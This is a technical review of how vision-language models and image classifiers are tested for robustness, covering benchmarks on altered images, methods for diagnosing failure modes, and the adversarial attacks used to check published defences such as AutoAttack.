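Other experiments also suggest that recognising the subject triggers the expected answer. Removing the background from the VLMBias pictures, or replacing it with something unfamiliar, raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

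*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in newer models. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models seem to take the expectation from the picture rather than the wording.

### How SABRE makes new images

Lan, Sun and colleagues argue that fixed tests can't keep up with new models. In *SABRE* (2026), published in August, they describe a program for producing new tests in five steps:

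1. The tester writes a task design in ordinary language. It describes the weakness to test, the change to make and everything that must stay the same. The tester also specifies the format of the data and the type of question.
2. GPT-5.4 turns this design into plans for individual cases, with instructions for the image generator, questions and right answers.
3. Image generators produce each picture and, if the plan requires it, an edited version.
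4. Gemini 3.5 Flash answers the questions, and the program discards the cases it gets right.
5. People check the remaining cases. They can correct a question or answer, repair a picture or reject the case.

The repair tool is useful because asking an image generator to fix one small object often changes other parts of the picture. The reviewer draws a box around the defect. The program cuts out this area with a small margin, has an image generator repair it, and blends the result into the original:

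final patch = A × repaired patch + (1 − A) × original patch

A is 1 in the middle of the defect and falls gradually to 0 towards the edge, so no visible seam remains. In a survey, 20 participants preferred this method in 93.5% of 400 comparisons and the same repaired patch without blending in 2.5%. The survey covered only the removal of objects, not their replacement.

Lan and colleagues estimate that 100 finished cases for one of the test's four parts cost $43 to $55 in model fees and take 1.5 to 2.9 hours of human work, excluding the time spent designing the task.

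SABRE uses a model's answers to select pictures, but not to decide how to alter the next one. In this respect it resembles ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because one classifier got them wrong.

### Four kinds of conflict

The main test has four subsets of 100 cases each, with 600 pictures and 1,000 questions in total.

| Subset | Example | What the model must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A toaster replaces the microscope in a laboratory | Whether each object is visible, before and after the edit |
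| Texture | A ceramic mug gets a furry surface | Whether the mug has each surface, before and after the edit |
| Attribute | A chair has five legs | The number of legs |
| Language | A box is closed | What is inside, with "unknown" as the right choice among four |

In the Context and Texture subsets, a model gets a case right only if it answers all four yes-or-no questions correctly. The next table gives the six models' scores.

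| Model | Context | Texture | Attribute | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 40% | 17% | 58% | 31.3% |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 7% | 52% | 17% | 17% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3% | 46% | 14% | 29% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 52% | 26% | 11% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 28% | 20% | 23% | 18.0% |
| Grok-4.3 | 4% | 28% | 16% | 23% | 17.8% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the filtering model, did much better on five older tests of similar weaknesses. It scored 60.3% on VLMBias, 70.3% on ViLP, 81.6% on HallusionBench, 82.3% on PhD-CCS and 90.0% on VLind-Bench.

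### What the SABRE scores measure

Much of the gap between SABRE and the older tests comes from the filter, which removes candidates that Gemini 3.5 Flash answers correctly. According to Lan and colleagues, about 50 of every 100 Context candidates get through. Reviewers then reject about 10 of those 50. If the 50 candidates removed by the filter were all valid, the model would have scored roughly 50 out of 90, or 56%, on an unfiltered version. That is far from 0% and close to its result on VLMBias.

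The other five models also scored below 32%, although the filtering did not use them. They averaged 22.7%, almost the same as Gemini's 22.3%, so the pictures expose weaknesses that models from several companies share. But the filter probably lowered their scores too, because models tend to fail on the same pictures.

Gemini 3.5 Flash's score above zero is surprising, since the program should have discarded every case the model could answer. Reviewers may have turned some failures into successes by repairing pictures or correcting reference answers, and the model may answer differently from one run to the next. Lan and colleagues don't explain the 52% on Texture.

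The strict scoring also lowers the numbers. Guessing four yes-or-no questions independently succeeds only 6.25% of the time, and four of the six models did worse than that on Context. The individual questions show that they weren't guessing:

| Context question, using the laboratory example | Right answer | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is a microscope visible before the edit? | Yes | 72–99% |
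| Is a toaster visible before the edit? | No | 62–94% |
| Is a microscope visible after the edit? | No | 0–33% |
| Is a toaster visible after the edit? | Yes | 52–88% |

The models answered 61% to 66% of the individual questions correctly. Nearly all of them usually recognised the toaster but also reported that the missing microscope was still there. Random guessing would get the microscope question right half the time, so this error is systematic.

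Some of it may be a general tendency to answer "yes". GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3 reported a toaster in about a third of the pictures that didn't yet contain one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite tendency. It was best at noticing that an object was absent, but it overlooked almost half of the new objects.

People might miss some of these changes too. The designs specify small objects in crowded scenes, and the reviewers had a description of where to look. Lan and colleagues report no scores for people who answered the questions without that description, so it is unclear how far below human performance the models are.

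The Language subset does not test vision, because the picture never shows what is in the closed box and a model that always chose "unknown" would score 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first only because of this subset. Averaged over the other three subsets, Gemini 3.5 Flash would lead with 26.0%, ahead of Kimi-k2.6 with 25.3% and Claude with 22.3%.

The models also had little opportunity to check their answers. Most ran with reasoning switched off, and nearly all could produce at most 8 to 16 tokens (short pieces of text). The scores therefore reflect quick answers, and models that reason first could score higher.

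To test whether the generated pictures themselves caused the errors, Lan and colleagues repeated the Attribute test with edited versions of 20 real photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 6 of the 20 photographs (30%) and 26 of the 100 generated pictures (26%). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 15% to 52% for the photographs and 18% to 35% for the generated pictures, so the two accuracies could be equal or could differ by 20 points. An image generator also produced the altered parts of the photographs, so the control doesn't rule out errors caused by the editing.

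The same program produced two smaller tests of 20 pictures each. One asks for exact counts of dozens of objects among lookalikes, and no model got more than one right. The other asks about the positions of coloured shapes in a three-dimensional grid, and no model got any right. The program can therefore produce difficult tests of other skills, but the filter and the small samples limit what we can conclude about the models.

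### Rewriting existing test questions

An older method alters existing test items while keeping the right answer. In *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were concerned that models had already seen the test images during training. In the worst case they examined, 84% of a test's images closely resembled an image in a large training collection. Similar images aren't necessarily copies, but the figure is high enough to justify making new versions.

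The program can add an object to a picture, remove one, or extend the picture beyond its edges. It can also rephrase the question, replace words in it, or add helpful or irrelevant text. GPT-4V suggests objects that shouldn't affect the answer, and an image editor makes the change. Another model, InternVL-2, then checks whether the original answer still holds. After five failed attempts, the program uses the original item, which makes the measured effects slightly smaller.

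The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o on SEEDBench, a multiple-choice test.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.6% |
| Object added | 70.9% |
| Object removed | 78.1% |
| Picture extended | 73.7% |
| Words replaced | 77.0% |
| Question rephrased | 75.9% |
| Helpful text added | 78.3% |
| Irrelevant text added | 74.7% |

Adding an object did the most damage. Editing alone probably wasn't the reason, because removing an object also requires editing and accuracy rose slightly.

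Some of the loss may come from wrong labels. In a human check, the original answer was still correct for 96% of the altered pictures and 97% of the altered questions. If the correct answer changed for 4% of the pictures with an added object, and GPT-4o was marked wrong on all of them, this would explain about 3 of the 6.7 points it lost.

Combining an added object with irrelevant text had a much larger effect on MM-Vet, which has open-ended answers, than on MMBench, which is multiple choice. On MM-Vet, GPT-4o fell from 73.9% to 43.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 70.8% to 26.1%. On MMBench, they lost 6 and 13 points. The large drops on MM-Vet are the least certain results, because the human check didn't include MM-Vet or any combined changes, and VLTest's results showed that two changes that are harmless separately can alter the right answer together.

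These models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. VLMBias and SABRE test whether a model notices something unexpected. The method still complements them because it tests whether a model can ignore something irrelevant.

### What newer models have overcome

Scores on VLMBias have risen quickly.

| Model | VLMBias score |
|---|---|
| Average of five models from early 2025 | 17.1% |
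| GPT-5 | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.3% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 83.6% |

The last figure comes from AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects benchmark results and ranked ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro first in October. The scores may come from different test conditions, but the rise is too large to dismiss, and altered logos and animals like those in VLMBias no longer defeat every model.

Progress on one kind of picture doesn't guarantee progress on another. GPT-5 was right on 85% of the altered chessboards but only 5% of the animals with an extra leg. VLMBias has also been public since May 2025, so developers may have trained newer models on similar pictures. New pictures would better test whether a model has learned to look more carefully in general.

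CounterCount tests 16 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair has a normal picture and an altered one, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Alzahrani and colleagues checked every pair by hand and didn't choose pairs because models failed on them. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures.

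Claude Sonnet 5 was the best model on normal pictures, with 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Two much smaller open models did better on the altered pictures, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. A high score on normal pictures is thus a poor guide to how a model handles altered ones. Of the wrong answers on altered pictures, 77% gave the usual number, so the failure that Vo and colleagues described in 2025 persists in newer models, though in a milder form.

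Other tests also show signs of progress. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many of the newsletter's own image problems, while Google's Gemini models did not.

### Reasoning and image tools

Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for their main results. Switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. Warning all 16 models that some pictures had been altered raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The models remained far less accurate than people in both cases, although larger commercial models might benefit more from reasoning.

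Longer reasoning doesn't always give better answers. On VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still. The decline doesn't prove that the extra reasoning lowered accuracy, because models may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for them.

Asking a model to count carefully can correct a miscount in individual cases. A reader's comment on the newsletter AGI Friday describes a test with a picture of a hand with six digits. The model Sol miscounted the digits three times in a row, but each time it answered correctly when asked to count systematically. Claude Opus 5 answered correctly without the extra prompt.

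In tests by Vo and colleagues, access to tools for cropping and enlarging pictures raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 23.2% to 25.1%. The model used the tools on only about 30% of the questions. It answered 52% of those correctly, but it may have chosen questions that suited the tools. Even with the tools, it counted only 8% of the altered animals correctly.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) removed this choice by giving models ready-made crops and enlargements. Without these, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on normal pictures and 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The extra views helped both models, but several open models gained nothing or did worse. The main questions mentioned what is usually true before asking about the picture, so the wording may have caused some of the errors.

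Adding labels to regions of the image didn't solve the problem either. When Lan and colleagues tried one such method, Qwen 3.5's average SABRE score fell from 23.0% to 16.8%.

The clearest remaining weakness is failing to notice that something is missing. In CounterCount, models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases when the editor had removed a part, but in only 22% to 36% when it had added one. The models in SABRE likewise recognised most of the new objects but rarely noticed that the old one was gone. A company that wants to use a model to inspect products should therefore test it on pictures with missing parts as well as extra ones.

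## When do separate failures amount to a diagnosis?

Separate failures amount to a diagnosis when a tester can name a condition they share and confirm it with two tests. The model must fail unusually often on new images that meet the condition, and its failure rate must return to normal when only that condition is removed. A factory can do little with a list of fifty missed defects, but if it learns that the model misses defects under reflections, it can move its lamps.

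### From failed images to a failure mode

The work has four steps:

1. Group the failed images that resemble one another.
2. Describe the condition they share, for example "stop sign in snow". With a renderer, the description can be a range of settings, like the failure region that Ruiz and colleagues mapped for face recognition.
3. Collect or generate new images that meet the description, and measure how often the model fails on them.
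4. Remove the condition, keep everything else the same, and measure again.

The third step is necessary because some groups have high failure rates by chance. Suppose a model fails on 10% of all images, and a program sorts the images into 200 random groups of 20. A typical group contains two failures, but there is a 90% chance that at least one group contains six or more. The model seems to fail on at least 30% of images like those in that group, but it would fail on only 10% of new images of the same kind.

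Descriptions of a model's failures can also be misleading. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 participants groups of photographs on which an object detector had done badly. Two programs had formed most of the groups by clustering similar images. The participants wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the detector failed, and the researchers checked each description on a new sample of up to 40 photographs that matched it.

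Descriptions of the programs' groups were right more often than descriptions of randomly chosen failures. But the number of photographs in a group that fitted a description didn't predict whether the description was right. For example, if 18 of 20 missed stop signs are covered in snow, that doesn't establish snow as the cause, because the group leaves out the snowy signs that the detector found. People also often described the same group differently.

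### Backlighting or camera height?

Even a description that passes the third step can name the wrong cause. Suppose a model that detects bicycles at road crossings misses 73 of 200 backlit bicycles (36.5%) but only 47 of 800 others (5.9%). New photographs from the same cameras give the same result, so backlighting seems to be the cause.

However, most of the cameras that face the evening sun are mounted high on poles. To separate the effects of sun and height, the tester takes 200 new photographs for each combination. All the figures are invented.

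| Light | Camera | Missed in the original photographs | Missed in the new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From behind | High | 72 of 180 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| From behind | Low | 1 of 20 (5%) | 11 of 200 (5.5%) |
| From the front | High | 8 of 20 (40%) | 78 of 200 (39%) |
| From the front | Low | 39 of 780 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

Changing the light barely affects the failure rate, but lowering the camera brings it back to normal. The cause is the high camera, or something that always comes with it, such as the steep view. The original photographs already suggested this, but two of the rows had only 20 pictures each, which was too few to confirm it, since one failure in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%.

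If the rate had been 40% only in the first row, the diagnosis would have been the combination of backlighting and a high camera, and removing either one would have helped.

### Skin tone and hair length

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case of this kind. Buolamwini and Gebru had used photographs of members of parliament to test commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups, which suggested that skin tone was part of the cause. But almost none of the light-skinned women in the photographs had short hair, so skin tone and hair length varied together.

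Balakrishnan and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People then judged what each face looked like, because the generator didn't always produce what the researchers had requested. The researchers removed unrealistic or ambiguous faces and those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 pictures.

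They tested two classifiers of their own, which had shown the same pattern of errors on the parliamentary photographs. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on error rates. Hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and gender all affected them, and the rates were higher for women with shorter hair.

The two diagnoses lead to different repairs. If skin tone is the cause, the developer should add photographs of dark-skinned women to the training data. If hair length is the cause, the developer should add short-haired women and long-haired men of all skin tones. Either way, the model did have a higher error rate for the dark-skinned women in the original photographs.

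The experiment also had hidden factors. The generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, and it tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female. The earrings may have helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women, which could have concealed an effect of skin tone. The researchers noticed this only after people had judged the pictures. They also didn't test the commercial programs, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of skin tone in those programs.

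### Does the failure rate rise with the condition?

Some conditions come in degrees, so a tester can check whether errors become more frequent as the condition becomes stronger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, built this check into a program for models that locate objects. A language model suggests conditions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and adds others from descriptions of the test images. A vision-language model then gives each object a score

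c = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

where "yes" and "no" stand for the model's raw scores for those two answers to the question of whether the condition holds. The program accepts a condition only if errors become more frequent as c rises.

The program accepted "dumpsters that look like trucks" as a cause of false detections. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and it had too few examples to accept or reject cars largely hidden by trees. On a test set with failure modes defined by experts, the program produced 102 conditions. Of these, 74% matched a failure mode on the experts' list, and together the conditions covered 90% of that list. An older method that combines simple tags produced 3,666 conditions, of which 36% matched.

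Compared with accepting every condition above a fixed error rate, the trend check itself raised the F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, by only 3.7% on average. The main version looks for the steepest trend in any small range of scores, and the steepest of many trends can easily be due to chance. A stricter version, which requires a strong and statistically significant correlation, did about equally well. Neither version rules out the possibility that a second factor causes the errors. In the bicycle example, the cause could be camera height, with errors increasing with backlight only because the highest cameras get the strongest backlight.

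### Searching for topics with AdaVision

People can also look for shared conditions during the search, instead of sorting failures afterwards. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, introduced AdaVision, in which a person and several models search together. A topic is a group of images that a short phrase describes, such as "stop sign in snow". A topic t counts as a bug if

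P(failure | t) ≫ P(failure)

so the model must fail much more often on that topic than on images in general.

The tester enters a topic, and the program retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images from the web. The tester marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong and some pictures as off-topic. The program then picks up to three of the marked pictures and searches for new ones that resemble both these and the topic's description. It prefers pictures on which the model was confidently wrong, by giving each picture the weight

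1 − y × s

where s is the model's confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a failure has a weight of 1.9 and a success 0.1, so the failure is 19 times as likely to guide the next search.

In a second loop, the language model GPT-3 suggests new topics by completing prompts such as "List some conditions a stop sign could be in that would make it hard to see". It also receives the topics that have caused the most failures so far. The tester chooses which suggestions to explore.

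Gao and colleagues tried AdaVision with 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. They tested a large ImageNet classifier, Google's object detector and a program that writes captions. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and the same time with a version that searched only by topic name and suggested no topics.

People found nearly twice as many failures with the full program as without it. With it, 28 of the 40 found at least one topic with 8 or 10 failures, depending on the task, compared with 16 without it. Twelve found two or more such topics with the program, compared with one without it. For instance, Google's detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow, and the classifier reported microwaves on kitchen worktops that had none.

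These counts measure how well people found failures, not how often the model fails on a topic, because the program searched for pictures like those the model had already failed on. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a separate check on 30 topics from AdaVision sessions and 30 from each of two versions of Domino, a program that groups failures and describes them automatically. For each meaningful topic, they searched by its name alone and labelled the first 50 matching pictures.

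| Source of the topics | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs of the objects | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first version | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second version | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The AdaVision topics were real weaknesses of ViT-H/14, the classifier that people had tested, and also of ResNet-50, which nobody had used in the search. The comparison with Domino is less fair because Domino looked for failures in ImageNet photographs, while AdaVision searched the same web collection that supplied the new pictures.

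AdaVision doesn't carry out the fourth step. Photographs that fit "banana on kitchen countertop" differ from ordinary photographs of bananas in more than the countertop, since the banana may also be smaller or surrounded by other objects. Editing out the countertop would help establish whether it causes the errors.

### A high failure rate from a few templates

The question-writing model in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* illustrates how much a search can repeat itself when it earns nothing for variety. This questioner alters questions instead of images, but an examiner that alters images faces the same danger. Its reward is

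R = a × (m + t) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the tested model answers correctly. The numbers a and b are weights. The variety of the questions enters through m and t:

- m is 1 minus the similarity in meaning to the closest earlier question about the same image that the model got wrong.
- t is 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of earlier questions that started with the same two words.

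Suppose a is 1 and the model gets two valid questions wrong. One starts with "How many", like 99 earlier questions, and has an m of 0.2, so it earns 0.21. The other has a new opening and an m of 0.7, so it earns 1.70.

The researchers trained the questioner with and without these rewards for variety. The tested model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the images were 1,000 everyday photographs.

| Rewards for variety | Valid questions answered wrongly | Variety of openings | Skills covered |
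|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.70% | 0.16 | 108 |
| Meaning only | 56.54% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Meaning and opening | 47.58% | 0.53 | 126 |

Without the rewards, the questioner relied on a few templates, such as "How many", that the model often got wrong. Of the three versions, this one had the highest failure rate but explored the least, so failure rate alone is not enough to compare them.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether questions were valid and whether answers were wrong. People agreed with it on 80% of 2,000 decisions about questions and 75% of 1,200 decisions about answers. The exact failure rates are therefore uncertain, but the repetition is clear from the wording of the questions.

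The skills in the table aren't confirmed failure modes either, although the paper's conclusion calls the 126 skills "failures". A model listed the skills each question required, a program grouped them, and a skill counted if more than 20 questions required it, regardless of how often the answers were wrong. The 11 skills that only the trained questioners covered had an average failure rate of about 50%, hardly above the overall rate of 47.58%. A question also required 3.3 skills on average, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill was missing. A tester could check "damage detection", for example, by asking questions that don't involve damage but are equally complicated and about the same objects.

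Merging similar failures during the search can also reduce repetition. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a program in which a teacher model groups the new failures after each round and rewrites a list of suspected weaknesses to remove duplicates. The program eventually rewrote every entry on the original list and added new ones, including nonsensical arithmetic.

### Changing one feature at a time

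A tester can look for a cause more directly by changing a single feature of an image and watching the model's response. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a program that does this using StyleGAN. StyleGAN is an image generator with thousands of internal settings, many of which control one feature, such as eyebrow height or lighting, fairly independently of the others.

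Detect generates a face and calculates which settings affect the score of the model under test most. It then changes these settings one at a time. When a change lowers the score sharply, a vision-language model compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. Glasses are relevant to a classifier that detects glasses, but eyebrows aren't. An irrelevant feature is called spurious if

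|F(x′) − F(x)| > τ

where F is the model's raw score, x and x′ are the pictures before and after the change, and τ is a threshold. Chen and colleagues set it at 40% of the original score.

One study compared two glasses detectors with almost the same accuracy, a ResNet-50 (99.70%) and a vision transformer called SWAG (99.17%). It analysed the altered pictures that lowered the score by more than the threshold, leaving out settings that affected only one picture.

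| Model | Relevant feature changed | Irrelevant feature changed | Share irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 329 | 86 | 21% |
| SWAG | 55 | 113 | 67% |

SWAG reacted to the width of the face and the lighting, and ResNet-50 to eyebrow height and clothing. Ordinary accuracy didn't reveal this difference. But the share of each model's reactions that were to irrelevant features exaggerates it, because both models reacted to such features a similar number of times. SWAG's share is high mainly because it reacted much less often to relevant changes.

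A model can also still answer correctly after a large drop in score. If the raw score for glasses falls from 10 to 6, the drop reaches the threshold, but the corresponding probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.75%. The results therefore show which features influence the models, but not how often those features cause errors.

The settings don't separate features perfectly either. Changing the glasses can slightly change the shading or the eyebrows, and a change labelled "eyebrow height" may also alter the upper edge of the frames. People need to check what else has changed, as with the beards and earrings in the hair-length experiment.

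### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

If a diagnosis is right, training the model on images that meet the condition should reduce the failures. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 pictures, 20 from each of the 30 AdaVision topics. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the same number of ordinary photographs of the same six kinds of object. They tested both models on pictures that were in neither training set.

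| Test pictures | Before | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained on AdaVision topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 topics, same web collection | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The 30 topics, Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Other difficult topics with the same objects | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The repair worked on new pictures, including those from a different source, and overall accuracy on ImageNet didn't change. The model had therefore done more than memorize the 600 training pictures.

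The result is less convincing as a test of the 30 diagnoses. Training on ordinary photographs produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on the 30 topics, and the AdaVision pictures added the other 8.7. But the AdaVision pictures also added 9.1 points on difficult topics that weren't in the training set, such as crocs or a lemon with a smiley face. Much of their benefit seems to come from training on difficult pictures of these objects in general. Some of it was specific to the 30 topics, since the AdaVision pictures halved the errors that remained there after training on ordinary photographs, but cut those on the other difficult topics by only about a quarter.

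Chen and colleagues also repaired their ResNet-50 by training it on a mixture of original photographs and pictures from Detect. Accuracy on Detect pictures not used in training rose from 93.5% to 100%, and accuracy on real photographs stayed at 99.7%. But the training and test pictures came from the same generator, and the random split may have put altered versions of one face in both sets. The model may have learned to handle that generator's pictures without becoming more reliable on difficult photographs. Alcorn and colleagues' retraining on rotated objects had a similar limit.

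Zhang and colleagues used a stricter control when they repaired a bicycle detector, training both versions on the same photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average precision from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to photographs of bicycles partly hidden by people raised it to 33.6. But the score covers all bicycles, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the partly hidden ones. Giving the extra weight to other difficult photographs might have worked equally well.

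Retraining can fail even when the diagnosis is right, because the model may need far more examples, as may have happened when Madan and colleagues retrained a model on artificial data without success. A better test is to compare rival diagnoses. In the bicycle-crossing example, the tester could train one copy of the model on backlit photographs from low cameras and another on front-lit photographs from high cameras. If the high camera is the cause, the second copy should improve much more than the first on new photographs from high cameras, whatever the light.

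Repairing one weakness can also make another worse. A model may rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably when the model is used. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that when a developer removes a known shortcut, the model may switch to an unknown one. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) adds that edited images cover only some of a model's shortcuts, and cites an earlier finding that reducing reliance on one can increase reliance on another.

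Gao and colleagues tested the repaired model on 19 related topics, such as microwaves in kitchens, to check whether the repair had made it too ready to answer "banana". Accuracy on these topics rose slightly, from 91.3% to 91.9%. But the researchers chose the topics because they expected problems there, and they didn't search the repaired model again for unexpected failures.

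## How should an examiner be designed so that its score measures robustness?

An examiner's score measures robustness if the alterations it can make match the conditions in which people will use the model, and if its search is strong enough to find the failures among them. A weak search misses failures, so a fragile model looks robust. Allowing too wide a range of alterations makes every model look fragile, because the range includes images that nobody could recognise.

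### What the score guarantees

The worst-case score depends on the highest loss in the whole alteration space S, but a search tries only some of the settings. For each seed,

highest loss found ≤ highest loss in S

Suppose an examiner makes a model fail on 80 of 400 seeds, and people confirm that the right answer stayed the same in all 80 altered images. The model can then be made to fail on at least 20% of the seeds. The other 320 aren't necessarily safe, since a longer or better search might find failures on some of them too.

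A tester can prove that a failure exists with one confirmed image, but can rule out failures only by trying every setting. A score based on fewer settings can therefore depend heavily on the search method. The two methods that Shu and colleagues tried gave very different scores for the same classifier.

### AutoAttack and the published defences

Weak searches have long been common in research on pixel perturbations. Many papers proposed a defence, a way to make a network withstand such changes, and reported how well it survived the researchers' own attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested 49 of these defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly and on which no attack succeeds.

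For 48 of the 49 models, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8.

The most popular attack at the time was projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and reduces the total change whenever it exceeds the size limit. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often stops improving after a few steps, well short of the worst image. When that happens, running more steps makes the test look more thorough but doesn't make it stronger.

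The loss can also make the search fail. PGD normally uses the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class. If a model gives that class a probability very close to 1, small changes to the picture barely affect the loss, so the search has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's raw scores by a large number causes this without changing any of its answers. With raw scores of 10, 7 and 4, the top class has a probability of 95%. If the scores are multiplied by 100, a computer rounds that probability to 1.

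Croce and Hein therefore introduced a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

loss = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the raw score of the right class, z_other is the highest score of any other class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(10 − 7) / (10 − 4) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. An examiner that changes light and camera settings can have the same problem if it uses the probability of the right class as its loss and the model is extremely confident.

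AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other a version of the new loss. It also includes FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs. The table gives the robust accuracy of three defended models on small colour photographs, with each row named after the defence's first author.

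| Defence | Unaltered images | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

The choice of attack made little difference against Madry's defence. But FAB achieved nothing against Xiao's defence, and PGD with the usual loss achieved almost nothing against Pang's, although other attacks defeated that model on every image. An examiner with only one search method can fail in the same way, and the failure won't be visible in its score. The attacks also succeeded on partly different images, so Xiao's model had a lower robust accuracy against all four together than against the best single attack.

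AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for this kind of robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). But *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that add dummy classes to a network. AutoAttack counts pushing a picture into a dummy class as a success, but this does the defence no harm, so the test overstates the model's robustness. The examiner's loss therefore has to rise with the error that matters when the model is used. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes reliable evaluation as contested.

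### Testing the search on a planted failure

A tester can check a search by giving it a model that certainly has a failure. Shu and colleagues did this with camera angles, but their planted weakness was so large that random pictures would have found it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a more demanding version for pixel perturbations:

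1. Take an image and make random altered copies of it, some well inside the size limit and some exactly on it.
2. Keep the network under test, but replace its last layer with a new one that separates the two groups of copies.
3. Run the original attack on the new network. The copies on the limit belong to a different class from the original image, so at least one successful alteration exists.
4. Run a random search with about the same number of queries for comparison.

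They required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of the images. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 fell short.

In one case, the attack found a planted failure only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to code that let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After they fixed the code and increased the steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted failure, and the original model's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. Another defence used a detector to reject altered images, but its evaluation ignored the detector. An attack that accounted for the detector lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

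An evaluation must pass the planted test, but passing doesn't prove that it is sound. Two flawed evaluations passed. One used the model's own answer as the correct label, so on images that the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test couldn't detect this because the modified network classifies every original image correctly. In the other, random search alone found more than 75% of the planted failures, so the test was too easy.

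### How wide should the alteration space be?

Adding settings to S can raise the worst-case loss but never lower it, because the old settings remain available. A tester who keeps adding settings will eventually defeat any model.

Distance is a simple example. The width of an object in a picture, in pixels, is roughly

focal length in pixels × width of the object / distance

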